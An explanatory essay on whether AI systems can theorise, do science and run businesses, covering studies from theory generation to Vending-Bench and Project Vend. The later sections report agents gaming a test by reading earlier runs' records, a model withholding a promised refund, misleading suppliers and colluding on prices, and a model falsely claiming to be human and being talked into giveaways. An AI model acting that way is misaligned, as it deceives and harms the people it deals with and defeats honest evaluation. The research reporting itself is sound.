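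The subject was academic writing about inequality. The contestants had to predict which features of a paper, such as the share of women among its authors, are most closely associated with whether it discusses racial inequality, and in which direction. They did the same for gender inequality, then for pairs of features that matter in combination. They also had to draw and describe a theory to explain their predictions. Li and colleagues scored the predictions against patterns that a machine-learning program found in a large set of papers. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is the score expected from guessing, and −1 means complete disagreement.

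| Task | Average scientist | Average model | Scientists pooled | Models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The average model did better than the average scientist on two tasks and about equally well on the others. When the researchers pooled each group's predictions, the scientists did better on single features, though the difference was statistically significant only for race. Pooling works best when individual mistakes differ, because they partly cancel out, and the scientists' predictions were on average 86 percent more varied than the models'. Their theories also varied more, as at least 92 percent of the models' explanations fell into one tight cluster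 on each task, compared with less than a third of the scientists'.

Before seeing the results, the models wrote theories with about seven causal links and five unobserved factors. The scientists' theories typically had five links and two unobserved factors, and used less than half as many words. Two senior academics who didn't know who had written each theory rated the models' theories higher, as did a language model. The language model gave higher ratings to theories with more causal links, but those theories did not predict the patterns any better.

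This could be a problem for any system that selects hypotheses by having a language model judge them. A tournament could rank elaborate theories above accurate ones, and an agent that keeps adding detail to the winners could make this worse. Co-Scientist's evolution agent is also meant to simplify hypotheses, but simplifying doesn't help if the judge scores the longer version higher.

Li and colleagues also showed the scientists and the models the true patterns and asked them to revise their theories. The models changed their explanations 42 percent more than the scientists did. The scientists changed theirs most where their predictions had been furthest off, but the size of the models' changes was almost unrelated to how wrong they had been. This is a more serious weakness than an occasional bad prediction, because a good theorist should keep what worked and rethink what failed.

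The comparison has important limits. The machine-learning program found correlations, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a theory may be valuable even if it doesn't match those correlations. William Farr's mistaken theory that foul air caused cholera would have scored well on a test like this one, because he correctly predicted that low-lying districts would suffer most. The scientists also spent a median of just over two hours on the whole exercise, and only 17 of them had published on racial or gender inequality. The study is a fair comparison of quick theorizing, but good theories usually take much longer to develop.

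### Checking theories against later papers

Another way to test AI theories is to see whether later research supports them. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes Theorizer, a system from the Allen Institute for AI that produced 2,856 theories about AI and language processing from 13,744 papers. For each question it was given, Theorizer collected up to 100 relevant papers. A language model extracted the findings from each paper, wrote theories to fit them, and then criticised and revised its own work. A theory usually consisted of one or two laws, such as a claim that one thing increases another, with the conditions under which each should hold and the evidence for it.

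Theorizer used nothing published after June 2025. A language model then derived predictions from each law, and another program searched for papers from the following six months that had tested them. For every prediction, the researchers divided the number of supporting papers by the number that either supported or contradicted it. Three papers in favour and one against would give 75 percent. They compared theories written from the papers with theories that the same model wrote from memory, and asked for either accurate or novel ones:

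| Aim | Source | Average support | Laws that some paper tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Memory | 88% | 45% |
| Accuracy | Papers | 90% | 51% |
| Novelty | Memory | 34% | 4% |
| Novelty | Papers | 61% | 16% |

Reading the papers made a big difference when the model tried to be original, but little when it aimed for accuracy. The high scores in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because a law can score well by predicting that a familiar pattern will continue. Researchers also tend to publish experiments that worked, which would raise the score of any law predicting that a popular technique helps. The 61 percent is more interesting, though it is based on only 121 laws.

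Most of these laws seem closer to Kepler's than to Newton's. Jansen and colleagues ask for a plausible mechanism, but their test of prediction can't show whether the mechanism is right.

### Worlds with hidden laws

Theorizer had to wait for other people to do the experiments. A system can do its own in ARIA's virtual worlds, where the laws differ from ours. Each of the five worlds imitates a field, such as chemistry or ecology, and has about five laws. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a system called Albert, which divides the work among four agents. One explores, a second proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, a third picks one hypothesis, and a fourth carries out the experiment. The last three steps repeat until the third agent judges that Albert has found all the laws, or until 24 hours have passed.

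Albert's results were less even than a single general ability would have produced. It found all five laws of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a world about cause and effect, it found every law with Gemini and missed one with GPT-5.5. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, it found no more than three of the five laws with either model.

ARIA scored generously, counting the correct laws in the best of three attempts without penalising false ones. A system that listed five correct laws and ten wrong ones would have received full marks. In early runs, agents that could see the records of previous attempts sometimes looked there for answers instead of doing experiments, so ARIA isolated the runs from one another. ARIA describes this behaviour as smart, which is reasonable because old records are evidence, but a test of discovery has to prevent it.

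Finding five unfamiliar laws by experiment is a real achievement, and BACON would have needed someone to choose the variables and supply the data. But as in *NewtonBench*, a small set of laws was sure to exist, and Albert received a few instruments suited to finding them.

### Choosing experiments

Much AI research takes place entirely on computers, so an AI system can carry out a project without a laboratory. The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, was an early attempt at this. *The more you automate, the less you see* divides the work of such systems into generating hypotheses, running experiments, writing papers and reviewing them, and lists the first version of The AI Scientist as covering all four.

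Many of the first version's experiments failed because of coding errors. In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers by the second version to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers accepted one, which reported that a method for training neural networks had not worked, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The company found citation mistakes in the papers and judged none of them good enough for the main conference, which is harder to get into than a workshop.

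Models have since become much better at this kind of work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They set eight problems in AI research, such as selecting the best training data for a language model. The model being tested described experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one every time, ran them. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who used the same coding agent but could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results.

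They measured efficiency by how much computing time an entrant needed to match a rival's result. A model that matched the best expert's score in 20 hours instead of 40 would be twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert, mostly in salary.

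The problems suited machines because each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four problems are too few to make the drop statistically significant. Most of science is more like the problems with a hidden scoring rule.

Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Training the same network twice gives slightly different results, so the best experts measured this variation first and ignored any smaller gains. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

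Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model examine 540 of the models' final solutions for new ideas. Most tuned a known method or combined several, some changed a known component, and none contained a component missing from the literature. The human experts' solutions contained no inventions either. The problems evidently rewarded skilled use of known methods, so they can't show whether models or people are better at inventing new ones.

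The test also left out choosing a problem, which physicists consider a weakness of current agents. King agrees that people are still better at identifying important questions rather than merely tractable ones.

Finally, Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether separating the researcher from the coder affected the results. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs as a single agent, its efficiency was 0.80 times that of the best experts, compared with 0.84 when it shared the work with a specialised agent. The difference was well within the margin of error, and the single agent cost about half as much to run. Dividing the work may matter more in longer projects.

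## Business plans: from writing a plan to running a company

A founder, like a scientist, has to pick a problem and test an answer to it. Language models write business plans fluently, and since 2025 some have run small shops. But strategy scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg think AI lacks what a founder needs most.

### The Wright brothers' belief

A sensible forecaster believes a claim only as strongly as the evidence supports it. Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI systems are built to do this, because they learn from past data and reproduce its patterns. Founders and inventors sometimes need to believe something that the existing data don't yet support, which gives them a reason to produce new data. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch a data-belief asymmetry.

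Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of the time, agreed. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896, and Samuel Langley's attempts failed in public in 1903. That year the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew in December.

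The Wright brothers had asked why earlier machines failed, and decided they had to solve three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had compared the weights of birds, but the Wrights watched how birds held their wings in a turn. They built a wind tunnel, tested wings of many shapes at many angles, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures overstated lift. They used their theory of flight to decide which facts about birds mattered and which measurements to make next.

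Felin and Holweg think a valuable business starts in the same way, with a belief that rivals don't share and a series of experiments to test it. If every company asks the same AI system what will sell, they will all get much the same answer. Felin and Holweg accept that prediction from past data works well for routine decisions.

They also admit that they chose the example of flight with hindsight, and that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a belief is ahead of its time or deluded. A more basic problem is that the Wrights didn't need to believe more than the evidence supported. Suppose a test costs $50,000 and has a 1 percent chance of revealing a business worth $10 million. The test is worth $100,000 on average, so someone who expects the idea to fail should still pay for the test. An AI system could make the same calculation, though it would first need an idea worth testing and some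 way to estimate the idea's chances.

The paper claims that language models can't reason or solve new problems, but they have since solved many, including Erdős's unit-distance problem. Its claim about where unusual beliefs come from is harder to refute, because people chose the problems that the models solved.

### Replies from other strategy scholars

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) collects short essays from a debate on the subject. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School replied that the Wright brothers had 30 years of aviation research to build on, and that most innovation combines existing knowledge in new ways. He also thinks critics compare AI with an ideal strategist. Real executives work from rules of thumb and incomplete information, and even trained experts make many mistakes. In one study from his laboratory, experienced dentists missed about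 49 percent of cavities.

Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan argued that people, too, learn only from the past. He proposed having AI systems generate and score millions of combinations of business models and markets, much as a chess program makes up for its rough evaluation of each position by searching many positions.

Felin answered that there are astronomically many possible combinations and nearly all are useless, so the hard part is knowing which to consider. This is a good objection to blind search, and Deep Blue would have had the same trouble searching for explanations of cholera. It is a weaker objection to language models, which don't pick combinations at random. The unit-distance disproof shows that they sometimes pick an unlikely combination that works.

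Felin also cites language models trained only on text from before dates such as 1913, which repeat the dominant beliefs of their time. These models are small, so they are weak evidence for the same reasons as GPT-1900. His evidence about investors is more relevant. He describes a study by Bonelli, which found that venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools moved towards start-ups that resembled past successes and became less likely to back the unusual companies that became rare, very large successes. This is what we would expect from Felin and Holweg's argument, but the study looked at tools that spot patterns in data, not models that can reason about a plan.

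### Plans that investors like

The best-known experiment on AI-written plans began with 309 applications to a European start-up accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and advice. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, picked ten at random, five that the accelerator had accepted and five it had rejected. They gave GPT-3.5 each founder's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan, which covered the solution, the market and how to reach customers. They also used a language model to correct the spelling and grammar in the founders' own versions.

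They then recruited 250 people in the United States with experience investing in start-ups. Each judged ten plans and saw either the founder's version or the AI's, without knowing which.

| Measure | Founders' plans | Difference for AI plans |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | – | +0.14 standard deviations |
| Would accept into the accelerator | 57% | +5 points |
| Would like an introduction | 51% | +3 points |
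| Stated likelihood of investing (0–100) | 46.7 | +2.6 points |

The advantage was small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI plan would beat a randomly chosen founder's plan about 54 percent of the time. The advantage also came entirely from the weaker half of the sample, the plans the accelerator had rejected. The AI's versions scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than those plans, and about the same as the plans the accelerator had accepted.

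GPT-3.5 was weak by later standards, and current models would probably do better. But GPT-3.5 started from a problem that a founder had already noticed and described. In Felin and Holweg's terms, the founder had supplied much of the theory. The experiment therefore shows that a model can write a competent business plan based on someone else's insight.

Csaszar and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 as a judge, on 138 plans from a business school's start-up competition. Three to five investors had scored each plan. The model's overall scores correlated at 0.52 with the investors' average. The correlation was highest for scores of a plan's finances (0.57) and lowest for scores of how innovative it was (0.21).

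GPT-3.5 was apparently a better guide to the panel's opinion than another investor would have been. On the study's measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, pairs of individual investors scored only 0.25. At that level of agreement, one investor's score would have a correlation of about 0.38 with the average of four others, compared with 0.52 for GPT-3.5.

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) summarises a similar finding by Doshi and colleagues with GPT-4. Doshi's team generated 60 business models for start-ups and had language models compare them in pairs, then did the same with 60 real plans from an American university competition. Single AI judgements were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many of them produced rankings close to those of human experts.

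None of these experiments tracked which ventures succeeded. Investors and models may agree because both rate familiar, well-organised plans highly. Felin cites a study by Gius which found that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success. If that holds generally, a plan that everyone rather likes is a poor bet, and averaging many opinions hides the disagreement that best predicts success.

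### Predicting which ventures raise money

A later study, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), did compare predictions with what happened. It used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in the autumn of 2025. All had launched after the models' training ended, so no model could have seen the results. GPT-5 wrote an anonymous 500-word summary of each project. Nineteen language models then compared every pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more.

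The human competitors were 346 managers, who judged three pairs each, and three investors with business-school training, who each ranked all 30 projects on paper. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, and the share of pairs ranked in the right order.

| Forecaster | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
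| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

This is much better evidence than a panel's approval, because the backers were spending their own money. Gemini's lead over the best investor could still be luck (p = 0.063), because there were only 30 projects and Gemini was the best of 19 models. But most of the GPT-5 models also scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the models' success as a group is unlikely to be luck. The format may have helped the models, since each made 870 separate comparisons, while an investor had to rank 30 projects in one sitting.

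General ability did not reliably predict skill at this task. Claude models were among the strongest available but finished near the bottom of the AI ranking, and the smallest of three Gemma models beat the largest.

Money pledged on Kickstarter also isn't profit. A campaign can raise a lot of money and then fail to deliver its product. The models were ranking other people's ideas, in a category where past campaigns offer plenty of guidance. Felin and Holweg could accept the whole result and still say that the models had not founded a company.

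### Eight rounds of running a battery company

A manager makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. Allen and McDonald tested how well 34 models make such decisions in Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation, and compared their results with the past results of 249 MBA students. Over eight rounds, the player divides a research budget between an established battery technology, which brings in about 80 percent of revenue at the start, and a new one. The score combines total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue at the end. The researchers disguised the names in case the models had read about the exercise.

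Scores rose with each generation of models until early 2025, when OpenAI's small o3-mini did best of all and several models beat the students' average. Scores then fell, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 did worse than the students, although all three are stronger than o3-mini on most other tests. These three models made good profits from the old technology but invested too little in the new one.

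Allen and McDonald interpret this as a bias towards exploiting what already works, which fits Felin and Holweg's account. But a player who cares mainly about profit within the eight rounds has less reason to invest in the new technology, so part of the drop may reflect how the newer models understood the goal. The scoring rule rewards a particular balance between present and future, and real companies disagree about that balance. The models tested were also those of late 2025, and later ones may not share the fault.

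### Advice to small firms in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, measured how AI advice affected the revenues and profits of real businesses. They recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave a randomly chosen group access to a GPT-4-based mentor through WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide.

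After five months the researchers found no effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well at the start gained about 15 percent, and those whose businesses had been doing badly lost about 8 percent. These are revised figures from a later version of the paper; the first version put them at about 20 and 10 percent.

The first version suggested that struggling owners asked for help with harder problems. The later one found little difference in the questions or advice, and pointed instead to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out. Advice to lower prices and advertise more may help a shop with healthy margins but put one with thin margins out of business. The AI-written plans in the accelerator experiment showed the opposite pattern, improving most on those of the weakest founders. But investors judged those plans on paper, so nobody had to decide which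 parts to ignore.

Other experiments also suggest that the difficulty is sorting good advice from bad. The introduction to the journal issue that carried the strategy debate, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, describes an experiment by Sen and colleagues on finding useful comparisons between business problems. People rarely used a bad comparison but overlooked many good ones. Language models found most of the good ones, along with many that were false. In another experiment, by Kanis and colleagues, help from a language model led people to consider more factors in less depth and did not improve their forecasts.

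### Vending machines and an office shop

In 2025 the start-up Andon Labs began testing whether a model could run a business by itself. Its test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and keep the machine full. A formula sets how much customers buy, based on the price, the weather and the day of the week.

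Each of these tasks is easy, but the agent has to keep doing them for months. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but it lost money in its worst run. Models forgot orders or assumed goods had arrived when they hadn't, and then failed to recover. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, saw that the daily $2 fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

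A second version of the test simulates a full year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, tested in late 2025, ended with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6, tested in February 2026, ended with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, far more than even the better models made. Opus 4.6 also made some of its money dishonestly. It promised a customer a refund and didn't send it, misled suppliers, and agreed on prices with rival agents when several competed. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance.

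In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real business, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month. The model chose the products and prices and talked to customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The shop's funds fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

Few of Claude's mistakes involved difficult reasoning. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also let employees talk it into giving them discount codes. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, it agreed that the discounts were unwise, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it also claimed to be a person and said it would make deliveries wearing a blue blazer.

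The shop did better later in 2025, with newer models and better tools, and rarely had a losing week. Anthropic found that much of the improvement came from procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A second agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less because it approved most requests for lenient treatment. But when the *Wall Street Journal* installed a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give its stock away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

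Unlike the simulated customers, who could only buy or not buy, the real ones could argue. A program trained on millions of simulated years might excel at the simulation and still be fooled by a reporter with a forged memo, much as KataGo could be beaten with a ring of stones.

### One plan, compared with a game of chess

Training a machine for business is much harder than training one for chess, and an invented plan shows why. A founder with $40,000 wants to rent electric bikes to food couriers. Her theory is that couriers don't buy bikes because a breakdown costs them several days' pay, so they will pay extra for a bike with free repairs. She can buy 50 bikes at $800 each and rent them out for $40 a week each. She expects repairs to cost $10 a week per bike, and each bike lasts about 60 weeks.

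Nobody can list all of the founder's options the way the rules of chess list every legal move. For example, she could sell the bikes to the couriers in instalments, repair bikes they already own, or work for the restaurants instead. Some of the rules she faces are unclear or may change, such as the city's rules on whether she can charge 50 batteries in one building. Her goal is unclear too, because profit this year, growth and a good reputation call for different decisions.

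The founder gets feedback more slowly and from far fewer trials than AlphaZero, which could play millions of games to find out which moves work. She will learn within days whether couriers sign up, but will need more than a year to learn how long the bikes last. If she offers bikes to ten couriers and six accept, the true share who would accept could be anywhere from roughly 30 to 83 percent.

If she spends the $40,000 and fails, she also can't start over with a different price, as a chess player could with a different move. If she succeeds, she won't know whether her theory was right or fuel happened to be expensive that year. She could test the theory with a small experiment, offering some couriers the same bike without repairs for $30. If most of them prefer it, fear of breakdowns was not what held them back.

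Finally, other people react to the plan. A chess opponent also reacts, but within fixed rules and with a known aim. Here, a rival may copy the plan and force the rent down to $30. Free repairs may also attract couriers who are careless with bikes, raising repair costs to $18 a week.

| Situation | Rent less repairs, per week | Weeks to recover $800 | Profit per bike over 60 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
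| As planned | $30 | 27 | $1,000 |
| Rival forces rent down | $20 | 40 | $400 |
| Careless riders as well | $12 | 67 | −$80 |

The careless riders come because of the plan itself, so data from before she started would not have shown them.

Csaszar accepts that AI can't learn strategy the way it learned chess until researchers find a comparable signal of success, and he proposes building one from forecasting tests and simulations. *Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that companies will first hand over to AI the decisions where results are frequent and measurable, mistakes do little harm, the goal is easy to state and someone is accountable. Share trading met enough of these conditions for algorithms to take over most of it. If the founder's company grows to thousands of bikes, setting its weekly rents might too, since an AI system could try slightly different rents in different districts and keep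 what works.

Even then, someone would have to choose the target carefully, because a system set to maximise the number of bikes on the road would rent to even the most careless riders. And the system could start adjusting prices only after someone had guessed that couriers fear breakdowns and had risked $40,000 on that guess.
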